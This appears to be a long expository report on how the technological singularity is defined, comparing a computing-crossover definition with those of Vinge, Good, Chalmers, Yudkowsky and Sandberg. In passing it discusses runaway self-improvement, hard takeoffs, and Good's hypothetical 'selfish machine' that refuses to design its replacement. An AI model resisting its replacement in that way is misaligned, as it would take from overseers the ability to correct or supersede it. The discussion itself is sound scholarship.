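# Defining the technological singularity by the date when machine computation overtakes human computation

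## What a definition of the singularity has to settle

The technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point at which technology, usually artificial intelligence (AI), begins to change human life faster or more deeply than people can follow. Writers have used the term for the arrival of minds greater than human ones, the limit beyond which people cannot predict the future, a runaway process in which machines design better machines, and a growth curve that heads for infinity. Another proposal defines the singularity as the time when machines come to perform more computation than all human brains combined. In this report, "the crossover" means that time, and a "crossover definition" is one that equates the singularity with it.

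If machine computation overtakes human computation, the singularity has arrived under a crossover definition, but under the other definitions this event may or may not lead to it. People who use different definitions could agree about every computer and every brain in the world and still disagree about whether the singularity has happened, so better measurement alone cannot resolve the disagreement.

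Public statements in 2026 show how loosely people now use the term "singularity". *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) collects several of them. Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, told their investors in August that the world had entered the singularity on January 1. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, both said that it had begun. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind placed humanity only "in the foothills". As Kahn reports them, none of these statements is based on comparing machine and human computation, and the Collisons themselves called the term "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had already complained that, so far as he knew, none of the executives using the word had defined it. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he then tested several definitions, including loss of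 human control, the merging of people with machines and the end of our ability to foresee the future, and argued that the world of 2026 met none of them.

### A word borrowed from mathematics and physics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no value or stops behaving smoothly. For example, the function 1/(10 − t), where t is time in years, has a singularity at t = 10. Its value is 1 at t = 9, 10 at t = 9.9, and 100 at t = 9.99. At t = 10 it has no value because the formula divides by zero.

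Physicists use "singularity" for a breakdown in space and time. General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, implies that these breakdowns occur in some real circumstances, including at the centres of black holes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009) reports wide disagreement about how to define them. The most widely accepted criterion concerns paths through spacetime that end after a finite time for a particle following them. The SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* connects the mathematical sense to black holes and then to technology, which it describes as accelerating "off the map", beyond what anyone can predict.

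A few writers use "singularity" in its mathematical sense. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) describes it as a scenario in which self-accelerating advances produce "infinite progress in finite time". Most writers do not go so far. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh points out that the technological singularity is not a mathematical one, and that many of its proponents argue only for exponential growth. He treats this as a quibble before turning to other objections. An exponential curve has a finite value on every date, however steep it becomes.

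Most people who use the word "singularity" for technology are borrowing a metaphor from physics, where singularities are interpreted in two ways. Many physicists think that general relativity breaks down at its singularities and that a better theory would fix this. Others, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, see in them the promise of new physical phenomena. The technological singularity is ambiguous in the same way. It can mean that forecasters fail to predict what happens, or that the world goes through an upheaval, which might happen even if somebody had forecast it correctly.

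### Von Neumann's remark

The earliest known use of "singularity" for the course of technology comes from the mathematician John von Neumann, and the evidence for it is a single sentence by his friend Ulam (1958). In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a tribute written after von Neumann's death, Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live. He wrote that these gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs "as we know them, could not continue".

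*The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) calls this von Neumann's "canonical definition", but the sentence leaves out a lot for a canonical definition. It doesn't mention thinking machines, although von Neumann had worked on the theory of computing and Ulam describes that work elsewhere in the tribute. It dates neither the singularity nor the conversation. It is also a paraphrase, so it is unclear how much of the wording was von Neumann's own. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, who made greater-than-human intelligence the essence of the idea, wrote in *Technological Singularity* (1993) that he thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind.

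It is easy to read too much into the word "essential". In the mathematics of complex functions, a pole is a point near which a function grows without bound, while near an essential singularity the function approaches no limit, finite or infinite. Taken technically, the phrase would suggest a future that follows no trend at all, rather than one that grows without bound. Nothing in the tribute shows that either man meant this. Ulam (1957), in a letter to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, described the first draft as "written in haste" and still uncorrected. He had time to revise it before publication, but the letter is a reason not to draw strong conclusions from one word.

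Another passage of the tribute may help explain the metaphor. Ulam writes that von Neumann's knowledge of history shaped his expectations of the future through "a sort of analytic continuation". Analytic continuation extends a function from a region where its values are known into one where they are not. Ulam credits von Neumann with good guesses about the approach and course of the Second World War, and adds that the calamity von Neumann expected soon after the war never came. Ulam does not draw the connection himself, but to a person who forecasts by continuing the curve of the past, "singularity" would be a natural name for a place where the curve cannot continue.

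### Four questions

The remark leaves most of the definition open, and later writers have completed it in different ways. *Models of singularity extended abstract* (2011) observes that they often conflate several elements that probably, though not necessarily, occur in parallel, and that some critics would drop the term. According to AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, researchers who work on aligning AI with human aims have largely stopped using it. A less drastic option is to keep the term and ask what each definition measures, how much of that quantity is enough, whether the result is a moment or a period, and what supposedly follows.

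Definitions of the singularity differ mainly in what they measure. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* finds superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity in all careful accounts. Superintelligence is a comparison between minds, acceleration is a change in the speed of some process, and discontinuity is a break in human history. Any of them could in principle occur without the others. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told an audience at the International Monetary Fund in October 2026 that the singularity had begun, and his measure was the pace of science. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 477*, cites AI contributions to long-standing mathematical problems, the design of viruses and drug candidates, and the remote operation of laboratory equipment. A crossover definition measures operations per second instead. That quantity at least has a unit, whereas Walsh has to assume,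 for the sake of argument, that people can measure and compare intelligence.

A definition needs a threshold as well as a measure. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) distinguishes a weak singularity, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, from a strong one, in which it grows to infinity. The paper favours the strong version because a quantity that goes to infinity passes every finite threshold, so nobody has to agree on which one counts. But it concedes that various limits could stop the growth, in which case a strong singularity would never happen, however far machines had surpassed people. The weak version avoids that problem but leaves open whether "human" means a typical person, the best expert in each field, or humanity as a whole. If the measure is computing power, all living human brains together have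 about eight billion times as much as one brain.

Writers also disagree about how long the singularity lasts. In a 2005 passage quoted in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, the futurist Ray Kurzweil defined it as "a future period" of very rapid change, while the Collisons gave it a starting day. *AI singularity explained*, by Shivam, reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared it to falling into a black hole, where a traveller may be unable to tell from the inside when the crossing happens. A crossover is a moment, because two curves cross at a point. Estimates give a range of years because nobody knows the inputs exactly, so the range reflects uncertainty about the date rather than the length of the event.

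Finally, a definition has to settle what follows the singularity and whether that is part of the definition. Von Neumann reportedly held that human affairs as people know them would come to an end. If the definition includes that upheaval, nobody can confirm a singularity until the upheaval has visibly happened. If the upheaval is a separate prediction, the singularity may be easy to confirm, but confirming it doesn't show that the upheaval will follow, which needs its own argument.

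People who agree on a definition of the singularity can still disagree about whether it has begun. TechCentral's *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (2026) describes one such disagreement, between the technology commentator Steven Boykey Sidley and the computer scientist Benjamin Rosman. Both accepted recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own improved successors, as the test, but Sidley held that it had started and Rosman that it had not. Their dispute is about facts rather than the definition, and evidence from inside AI laboratories could in principle resolve it.

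### Criterion, cause, sign and basis for a forecast

Even with a definition in place, people can misjudge how a fact bears on the singularity. The fact may be the criterion, which makes it true that the singularity has happened. It may instead be a cause that helps bring the singularity about, evidence that it has happened or is near, or a basis for forecasting when it will come.

Adulthood is an everyday example. Where the law sets adulthood at eighteen, a woman becomes an adult on her eighteenth birthday, however immature she is. The birthday is the criterion. If adulthood instead means being mature enough to run one's own life, the birthday is only an unreliable sign of it, since some people mature earlier and others much later. A first job that taught her to handle money may be a cause of her maturity. When she was ten, her parents could have used her age, along with what they knew of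 other children, to forecast that she would be ready to leave home in about ten years. How her age bears on whether she is an adult therefore depends on the definition.

The role of a computing crossover depends on how the singularity is defined. Under a crossover definition, it is the criterion. If the singularity is defined by superhuman minds, the crossover could be a cause, if the additional computing power makes such minds possible to build, or a sign that they are near, if the two tend to arrive together. The trend leading up to it could also support a forecast, and Vinge used the steady improvement of hardware in this way. Each role requires its own support. Calling the crossover a cause requires a mechanism, and calling it a sign requires some reason to think that such a sign seldom appears without the thing it indicates. A forecast fails if the trend changes, or if the link between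 the trend and the event is weaker than the forecaster believed. A criterion cannot fail in these ways because it is true by stipulation, but people may reasonably ask why they should care about it.

Much of the argument in 2026 concerns whether a given development is a criterion for the singularity or only a sign of it. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, whom Shivam quotes, said that "rapid progress is not itself the singularity". Clark does treat rapid progress as a criterion, so Yampolskiy could accept all of Clark's examples and still reject his conclusion. Kahn reports that incorporations through Stripe's Atlas service more than doubled, that new sign-ups rose 50% in a year, and that the median new business was earning 50% more than the previous year's at the same stage. Nobody defines the singularity as a surge in company registrations, so these figures can only be signs. They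 also have a more modest explanation. The Nasdaq Economic Institute found a 20% rise in one-person firms since 2025, with little change in larger ones, and attributed it to AI tools that let a single owner do without employees. That is a real economic effect of AI, but on most definitions it could happen without a singularity.

### Units, stocks and growth

Any crossover calculation needs a unit. Older calculations use MIPS, millions of instructions per second, where an instruction is one elementary step of a computer, such as adding two whole numbers. The usual unit for AI hardware today is FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, which counts arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point, such as 1.5 × 2.5. No fixed rate converts one unit into the other, because the amount of work in an instruction varies from machine to machine. Brains have no rating in either unit, so the human side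 of the comparison depends on a brain estimate, the number of operations per second that a computer would need to match one brain.

It also matters whether the definition compares totals or additions. The computing stock is all the capacity in existence at a given time, including computers that are switched off, and the computing flow is the capacity added over a period, such as a year. In a hypothetical example, all human brains together amount to 1,000 units of computing, and population growth adds 10 units a year. Machines amount to 100 units and double every year. Over the coming year machines will add 100 units, so their flow is ten times the human flow. But the machine stock is only a tenth of the human stock and will not overtake it for more than three years. The crossover in flow comes about six years before the crossover in stock, and a writer who says that machines have "overtaken"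 people could mean either.

Growth of this kind is exponential, meaning that the quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal interval. If its doubling time, the time it takes to double, is one year, 1 unit grows to 1,024 in ten years. In general, a quantity that is C now and doubles every d years will be C × 2^(t/d) after t years, and will reach a threshold H after d × log₂(H/C) years. A thousandfold gap takes about ten doublings to close, which means ten years if the doubling time is one year and twenty if it is two. Going from one brain to eight billion takes about 33 doublings, so setting the threshold at "all humans" rather than "a human" can delay the date by decades.

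The crossover year stands out only because the definition uses the human total as a threshold. The growth formula has no special point. A stock of computation that doubles every year grows at the same rate before, during and after the crossover year.

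## Vinge: greater-than-human minds and the limit of prediction

Vernor Vinge, who did more than anyone else to attach the word "singularity" to technology, defined the threshold by greater-than-human intelligence rather than by computing. He taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and also wrote science fiction, where he first met the idea as a problem in writing stories. His 1966 story "Bookworm, Run!" is about a chimpanzee that experimenters raise to human intelligence. Commenting on it later in his collection *True Names and Other Dangers* (reproduced in *Vinge law*), he recalled that he had tried to extrapolate technology in a straightforward way and found himself "precipitated over an abyss". He thought writers meet this problem whenever they consider the creation of intelligences greater than their own. In his view, Mark Twain could have predicted television,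 but no dog could have. He thought that when such intelligences appear, history reaches a kind of singularity, where extrapolation fails and people need new models.

Vinge first wrote about the subject in an opinion column for the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni*. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls it "My first in-print fling at the Singularity". He built his 1986 novel, *Marooned in Realtime*, around the limit of prediction. In the novel, people who have travelled into the future inside stasis fields, where no time passes, come out to find that the rest of humanity vanished in the twenty-third century. Some think humanity became something greater, and others think something destroyed it. Because his characters missed the event, Vinge could write about a singularity without describing one. The writer Damien Broderick (2012), who calls the singularity "the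 Spike", credits the idea to Vinge's work of 1986 and 1993.

### The 1993 essay

Vinge set out the idea in full at a NASA symposium in March 1993. He expected the creation of "entities with greater-than-human intelligence" to cause a change comparable to the rise of human life on Earth. He listed four ways such entities might arise. Researchers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks and their users might together become a superhumanly intelligent entity. The link between a person and a computer might become so close that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent. Or biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

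Only the first of these is artificial intelligence in the usual sense. Vinge called networks and interfaces "intelligence amplification" and thought they were very likely an easier route than AI, because researchers would be building on human minds that already work. Having several routes made him more confident that one would succeed. He cared more about the result than the route: "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity." Without it, he expected only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

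He also distinguished two grades of superhumanity. A weakly superhuman mind is equivalent to a human one but runs faster, while a strongly superhuman mind is better in some way that speed alone cannot supply. To show the difference, Vinge imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would add up to any human insight. He suspected it would not. The distinction matters for a crossover definition because faster hardware is enough to make a program equivalent to a human mind weakly superhuman, but if he was right, no amount of extra speed would make it strongly superhuman.

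### Hardware as a basis for the forecast and a precondition

Three of the four routes depend on better hardware. In comments he added to the essay in 2003, Vinge wrote that the biological route depends on it too, though indirectly. Hardware had improved along an "amazingly steady curve" for decades, and based on that trend, he believed greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years.

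Vinge also wrote that it was "probably foolish" to expect computers to match human intelligence until they were as powerful as a human brain. He thought it possible but farfetched that somebody could get a human-equivalent mind out of weaker hardware by letting it think slowly. He thought it much more likely that the software would be tricky and take many false starts, in which case self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain.

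Vinge described a workshop held in August 1992 by Thinking Machines Corporation, a maker of supercomputers, where participants disagreed about how far computer hardware was from matching the brain. Some thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand. Others suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believe, which could leave computers short by a factor of ten billion. At the same rate of progress, closing the larger gap would take more than three times as long. Most participants agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec that computers would match the brain in ten to forty years.

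Vinge did not equate the singularity with machines matching the brain in raw power. In his 2003 comments, he considered the strongest argument against a singularity to be that people might build computers with enough raw power but fail to organise the parts into anything superhuman. In that case, the total computing power of machines could exceed that of all human brains without a singularity in Vinge's sense.

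### What the range from 2005 to 2030 means

Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would "be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." He gave calendar years because Charles Platt, another writer, had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. A forecast of "within thirty years" can never be proven wrong if each new speaker counts the thirty years from a later date.

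Vinge's range, like the range of years for a crossover, expresses uncertainty about when the event will happen, not how long it will take. Elsewhere in the essay he imagined the change coming "perhaps in the blink of an eye", and wondered what the world would be like a month or two later, or even a day or two later. He said he would be surprised by a date outside the range, but gave no probability. Read literally, his sentence also allows that the event may never occur, a possibility he discussed later in the essay.

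Counting ten to forty years from the 1992 workshop gives a range of 2002 to 2032 for computers to match the brain. This almost coincides with Vinge's window, though he did not claim to have derived one from the other. But he expected superhuman machines to come some time after computers matched the brain, so if that happened only in 2032, AI could hardly produce a singularity by 2030. The window makes more sense if Vinge expected the hardware to arrive early in the range, or thought that intelligence amplification might produce a singularity first.

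Vinge never changed his dates for the singularity. In 2003 he said the range was still reasonable, and Vinge (2010) repeated it at a conference on applications of AI. By then the fastest computers performed more than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and he judged that hardware was still improving as Moravec had projected. He took this as support for his schedule and did not suggest that the singularity had started. He thought that no one knew any more than before about the world after the singularity.

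### Two claims and the 1998 exchange

The 1993 essay makes one claim about what will exist and another about what people can know. Vinge separated them in 1998, when critics questioned the second. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, the economist Robin Hanson describes inviting 34 people to comment on the concept, hoping they would examine it more critically than was usual. Thirteen commented, Vinge replied, and an open discussion followed on a mailing list from 6 to 20 September.

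In his replies, Vinge reduced his position to two points. The first is that creating superhuman intelligence appears plausible if technical progress continues for another few years. The second is that such intelligence would produce forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

Either claim could be true without the other. People might build superhuman minds and still forecast their behaviour fairly well. Progress might also outrun human understanding without any superhuman mind, as von Neumann seems to have expected. In the mailing-list posts of Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Damien Sullivan said that supposedly no single person could fully understand a Boeing 747 any more. He concluded that large firms were already superhuman in a sense, but even if one rejects that conclusion, his example illustrates how technology could exceed any one person's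 understanding without a superhuman mind.

Nick Bostrom, one of the thirteen commentators, asked which of the claims belonged to the definition. If superintelligence arrived and progress accelerated sharply, but people could still predict the results, would there have been no singularity, or one whose nature Vinge had misjudged? Bostrom considered the question purely verbal, but worth settling so that people did not talk past one another. Vinge's remark about the "essence" of the singularity points to the second answer, as does his wording in a later talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*. In that talk, Vinge (2007) used the name for the creation of creatures "who surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension", and added that events beyond it are as unimaginable to us "as opera is to a flatworm". On this reading, the limit of prediction is a consequence of the singularity.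 The phrase "every intellectual and creative dimension" is also a stricter requirement than the "greater-than-human intelligence" of his 1993 definition.

### Objections to the limit of prediction

Vinge had written of an "opaque wall across the future", and several commentators thought this far too strong. Bostrom pointed out that the claim rules out all knowledge of the future, rather than just most of it. If it were true, nobody would have any reason to try to steer the singularity towards a good outcome, because nobody could tell what any present action would lead to. He also predicted that a superintelligence would probably spread into space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and that it would have the values its builders gave it if they made no serious mistake. Someone who knew those values would know something about the world it would try to create.

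The physicist Michael Nielsen argued that prediction does not require certainty. Before the American presidential election of 1996, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence made it very likely. A future is unpredictable in a strong sense only if people have no grounds for thinking one outcome more likely than another. Physics and computer science already rule out some outcomes. For example, no machine, however intelligent, is likely to send signals faster than light. Nielsen was less sure that anyone could say much about the politics or economics of a world with greater-than-human minds.

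Hanson disputed Vinge's analogy that superhuman minds would be to people as people are to goldfish. Goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of abstract thought. People can reason abstractly about minds unlike their own, and groups can understand systems too complicated for any one member. He therefore expected the future to become gradually harder to predict the further ahead one looks, as it always has, with no abrupt limit. In an exchange of posts, Hal Finney went further and argued that even insects predict people well enough for their own purposes. A butterfly knows nothing of human society, but its instinct to avoid large animals usually keeps people from catching it. Unaided people might likewise foresee some simple facts about superhuman behaviour while missing nearly everything else.

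Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. He still found a mild form of his claim very credible, that progress in a superhuman world would differ in kind from past progress and be harder to understand. His intuition favoured the strong form too, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible, in which the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a human being, with everything beneath it supplying extraordinarily good intuition. He also agreed that people should speculate about such minds, and he considered this "a matter of life and death" in a gradual transition.

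Vinge resisted attempts to broaden the idea. When the novelist David Brin described the singularity as one possible route to a higher and more knowledgeable society, Vinge answered that his own version was "a limited notion" and did not exclude the destruction of humanity. He told Anders Sandberg that he used the term for one particular form of progress and its consequences, though others could reasonably use it differently. He also did not mean that anything would become infinite, and he thought the word's greatest weakness was that it suggested this.

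Another participant, Michael Lorrey, suggested that the singularity is only a horizon, which recedes as people grow more intelligent and so never arrives. Vinge agreed that a person who became superhuman might see it that way. He kept the word "singularity" because "horizon" implies that the same person exists before and after the change. He compared the change to an embryo becoming a child. The child is in one sense an enhanced embryo, but the difference is so great that he found it odd to speak of the embryo's widening view. The limit of prediction therefore depends on the observer. It applies to people who remain as they are, while an augmented person might handle the same changes without difficulty.

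### The dispute over speed

After Vinge's concessions, the argument shifted from understanding to timing. Hanson accepted that superhuman minds might well appear sometime in the next billion years and transform the world in ways that are hard to imagine. As Hanson read him, Vinge expected these minds within a few decades and the transformation within a few years after that. Vinge argued for this speed by analogy. Natural selection tests changes by trying them in the real world, whereas people can test them in their heads, thousands of times faster. Computers that run simulations even faster should produce a similar jump.

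Hanson replied that history shows no simple link between the speed of thinking and the speed of progress. Economic growth had accelerated enormously over the previous hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed, and computers had become vastly faster over the last century without much increase in growth. Finney suggested that computers had been too small a part of the total. He wrote that in a comparison of "total brainpower vs total computer power", machines would dominate within a few decades. If their problem-solving methods were as good as people's, they might then multiply humanity's ability to solve problems by thousands or millions. Hanson answered that this might mean a doubling every two years or so, perhaps too slow for the scenario Vinge had in mind. Sullivan objected to comparing the totals, since people use most of their intelligence for seeing, hearing, talking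 and "surviving office politics", and very little for designing computers.

All three were discussing a computing crossover as a possible cause of faster progress, and none of them proposed it as a definition of the singularity. Hanson eventually concluded that Vinge's "singularity" meant little more than that big changes will come with superhuman minds. He said Vinge's opinions about how soon they would come, and how quickly the world would then change, were "not part of his concept". On that reading, Vinge's definition will still stand even if his forecast fails because 2030 passes without superhuman minds.

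### Soft and hard takeoffs

By 1998 Vinge was sorting possible futures into three groups: no singularity, a hard takeoff and a soft takeoff. The last two differ in how long the transition takes. In his 2003 comments he described a hard takeoff as taking a few hundred hours and a soft one as taking decades, or perhaps more than a century. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) said that a hard takeoff might take less than 100 hours and come without obvious warning, while a soft one would take years. He evidently meant these loose figures as illustrations.

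A transition lasting more than a century cannot fit between 2005 and 2030. If the window covers soft takeoffs as well as hard ones, it must refer to a particular stage of the process. The first appearance of a greater-than-human mind is the natural choice, since Vinge called that the essence. Even this stage might be hard to date. In the 2005 talk, he said the exact beginning and end of a soft takeoff could be "a matter of debate". If machines overtook people in one skill after another over several years, observers could agree about every result and still name different years for the singularity. With a computing crossover, they would have only one date to debate, but Vinge did not suggest using one.

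Vinge named three books as examples of a soft takeoff: Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, Moravec's *Robot* and Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*. His example of a hard takeoff was Greg Bear's story "Blood Music". He grouped these works only by the pace of the transition, so writers in the same group may still define the singularity differently.

Vinge hoped for a soft takeoff, because it would give people time to plan and experiment. He compared a hard takeoff to an avalanche or an earthquake, and the worst version he could imagine was the climax of an arms race between two states. But in September 1998, while admitting that betting on such things was foolish, he ranked a very hard takeoff as the most probable outcome and no singularity at all as the second most probable.

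### Signs that the singularity is not coming

The 2007 talk is about that second outcome. Vinge thought that if the singularity never happened, the most plausible explanation would be that people had never worked out how to "do the software". As a first sign, ambitious projects to exploit powerful hardware would fail in more and more spectacular ways, until their owners had to abandon them. Buyers would then lose interest in faster computers that nobody could use properly, and manufacturers would slow their schedules. Moore's law, the trend for the number of components on a chip to double about every two years, would end even though no physical barrier prevented it from continuing. Simple, regular hardware such as data storage would stagnate last. Vinge called this period the "Age of Failed Dreams" and pictured elderly nerds in 2040 wandering around and asking where the singularity was.

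Vinge proposed a half-serious formula, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", in which the maximum possible effectiveness of software grows only as the logarithm of hardware power. If a thousandfold improvement in hardware adds three units of effectiveness, the next thousandfold improvement adds only three more. Exponential growth in hardware would then yield only linear improvement in software. Vinge conceded that the formula was "a bungle" as it stood, because he had not defined effectiveness in a measurable way. Still, if software did improve this slowly, machines could overtake all human brains in raw computing without coming close to superhuman thought. Whether they would overtake them in that case depends on how soon buyers, disappointed with the software, stopped paying for faster hardware.

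Vinge named other signs that would point towards a singularity, none of which measures computing power. In 1998 he advised people to watch how engineers built their largest systems. If they kept specifying every step, he would bet on failure. If they turned to less predictable methods borrowed from biology, and the most powerful systems became easier to describe as animals than as machines, the singularity was probably on its way. He also named lasting technological unemployment, rather than jobs moving from one industry to another, and an end to the shortage of scientists and engineers at the most effective research organisations.

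Catastrophe could also prevent a singularity, regardless of progress in software. The Long Now Foundation hosted Vinge's 2007 talk, and its summary, *what if the singularity does not happen*, reports that he thought repeated cycles of disaster and recovery were the most probable future without a singularity. He still thought the singularity was the most likely non-catastrophic outcome, and said so again in 2010. He died in March 2024, before his predicted window of 2005 to 2030 had ended.

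## Self-improvement, growth curves and a singularity already past

Vinge's definition requires only that a greater-than-human mind exist. Decades earlier, the British mathematician I. J. Good had argued that such a mind would go on to build better ones. He wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that people could set a good enough machine to design an even better one, and that an "explosion" would then occur. Many later writers use "singularity" for this process, which they can define without adding up the computing power of machines or brains.

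### Good's argument and Chalmers's premises

Good (1965) gave the argument its best-known form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines would in turn design better ones, causing an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

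Good's argument has a gap because he compares the machine with a single person, while large teams design computers with the help of other computers. A machine could surpass every individual engineer and still make slower progress than the industry that built it. To start an explosion, it would have to outperform the industry or run in enough copies to replace it.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated Good's argument with explicit premises. He used "AI" for artificial intelligence at least equal to an average human, "AI+" for intelligence greater than that of the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for superintelligence, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

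1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise also includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a successful ban.

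Chalmers gives two main arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain appears to be a machine, and people will probably learn to emulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. If they use a method they can easily improve, such as machine learning, improving it should soon produce AI+. Brain emulation is not obviously such a method, because copying a brain more accurately does not make it more intelligent.

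Good contributed the third premise, which relies on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the one before, the forty-ninth generation is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, no generation ever gets more than about 21% beyond the start, so there is no explosion even though every generation designs a better one.

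Chalmers regarded diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but he thought the thesis plausible. He argued that among humans, a fairly small difference in design ability can separate someone who designs a computer, as Turing did, from someone who designs nothing important. This supports the view that ability matters a great deal at the human level, but it gives less reason to expect that the next improvement will remain achievable as machines become harder to improve.

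Chalmers showed that the argument doesn't require a single scale of intelligence, which many researchers doubt exists. It requires some ability, perhaps programming, that increases the power to create systems with more of the same ability. That ability must also be correlated with others that people care about, such as doing science. If the correlation is weak, an explosion in programming ability could change little else.

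Even machines capable of an intelligence explosion might not produce one. Chalmers thought the most likely reason was that people or machines would choose not to build successors. Good had already considered a selfish machine that refuses to design its replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

### Speed, software and hardware

Chalmers separates the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", an idea he traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose designers need two years to double the speed of computers, and machines as capable as human designers take over the job. After the first two-year doubling, the machines think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third six months, and so on. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds four, so an infinite number of doublings would fit into four years. Physical limits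 would stop the process before then, though perhaps only after the machines had become far faster than humans.

An intelligence explosion and a speed explosion could each happen without the other, since machines might become faster without becoming more intelligent, or the reverse. Chalmers distinguishes a loose sense of "singularity", in which ever faster technological change has unpredictable consequences, from a strict sense, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. He adopts a moderate sense between them, which is Good's intelligence explosion with or without a speed explosion.

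Computing power can help bring about a singularity in this moderate sense, but no particular amount of it defines one. Chalmers thought software was the biggest bottleneck, so he considered hardware trends a poor guide to dates. Good had predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. Writing in 2010, Chalmers said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, but thought it more likely than not before 2100.

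Later work at Forethought divides Good's process according to what the machines improve. In a software intelligence explosion, better software alone is enough for rapid and accelerating progress. Other versions also need better chip technology, and some need better chip production too. The software version could in principle occur before or after a crossover, with little change in the world's computing stock.

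### Three schools of thought

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, complained on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog (2007) that people were mixing three separate ideas into "Singularity paste". He called the ideas accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion, and gave each a core claim and a strong claim.

The core claim of the accelerating change school is that technological change speeds up further change, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. The strong claim is that this change also follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so forecasters can predict with fair precision when new technologies will arrive. Yudkowsky associated this school with Ray Kurzweil.

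The event horizon is Vinge's limit of prediction. Its core claim is close to the mild form that Vinge defended against Hanson. Its strong claim is that only someone at least as intelligent as superhuman minds could predict anything about a future that contains them. Yudkowsky's example was the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves a person could predict only if they played as well as it did.

The core claim of the intelligence explosion is that technology capable of improving intelligence creates a feedback loop, because more intelligent minds can improve the technology further. The strong claim is that this loop runs like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement leading on average to more than one further improvement of similar size. If each improvement led on average to 0.9 others, a chain would average ten improvements, including the first, before stopping. If each led on average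 to 1.1 others, the chain would on average keep growing until something outside it intervened.

Yudkowsky held that the three core claims support one another, but none of them implies the rest. Technology could accelerate without producing a superhuman mind, and a superhuman mind could appear but be unable to improve itself much. The strong versions of these claims tend to conflict. For example, a forecast of the world of 2099 that extends Moore's law past the arrival of superhuman AI contradicts the strong event horizon claim, under which no such forecast is possible. It also contradicts the strong intelligence explosion claim, under which progress would no longer follow the old curve once machines were driving it.

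Yudkowsky also expected a singularity theory to offer more than a definition. An old FAQ from the Extropians, a group of technological optimists, had defined the singularity as the time when technology develops fastest, just before it begins to slow. He asked why that moment should be interesting apart from its definition, and what was supposed to follow from it. The same questions apply to the date when machine computation overtakes human computation.

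### Sandberg's nine meanings

Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found more than three ideas in circulation. His survey lists nine meanings of the term:

| Meaning | What the singularity is |
|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Exponential or faster growth in technology, with economic and social change to match |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeding up the development of better technology |
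| Intelligence explosion | Intelligent systems improving themselves in a strong feedback loop |
| Emergence of superintelligence | The appearance of greater-than-human intelligence |
| Prediction horizon | The point beyond which people cannot predict the future |
| Phase transition | A shift to a new form of organisation |
| Complexity disaster | A crisis caused by growing complexity and interconnection |
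| Inflexion point | The point at which change stops accelerating and begins to slow |
| Infinite progress | Progress in some field reaching an infinite rate in a finite time |

Some of these are close to opposites, since acceleration ends at an inflexion point but has no limit under infinite progress. Sandberg thought few people, if any, considered infinite progress plausible.

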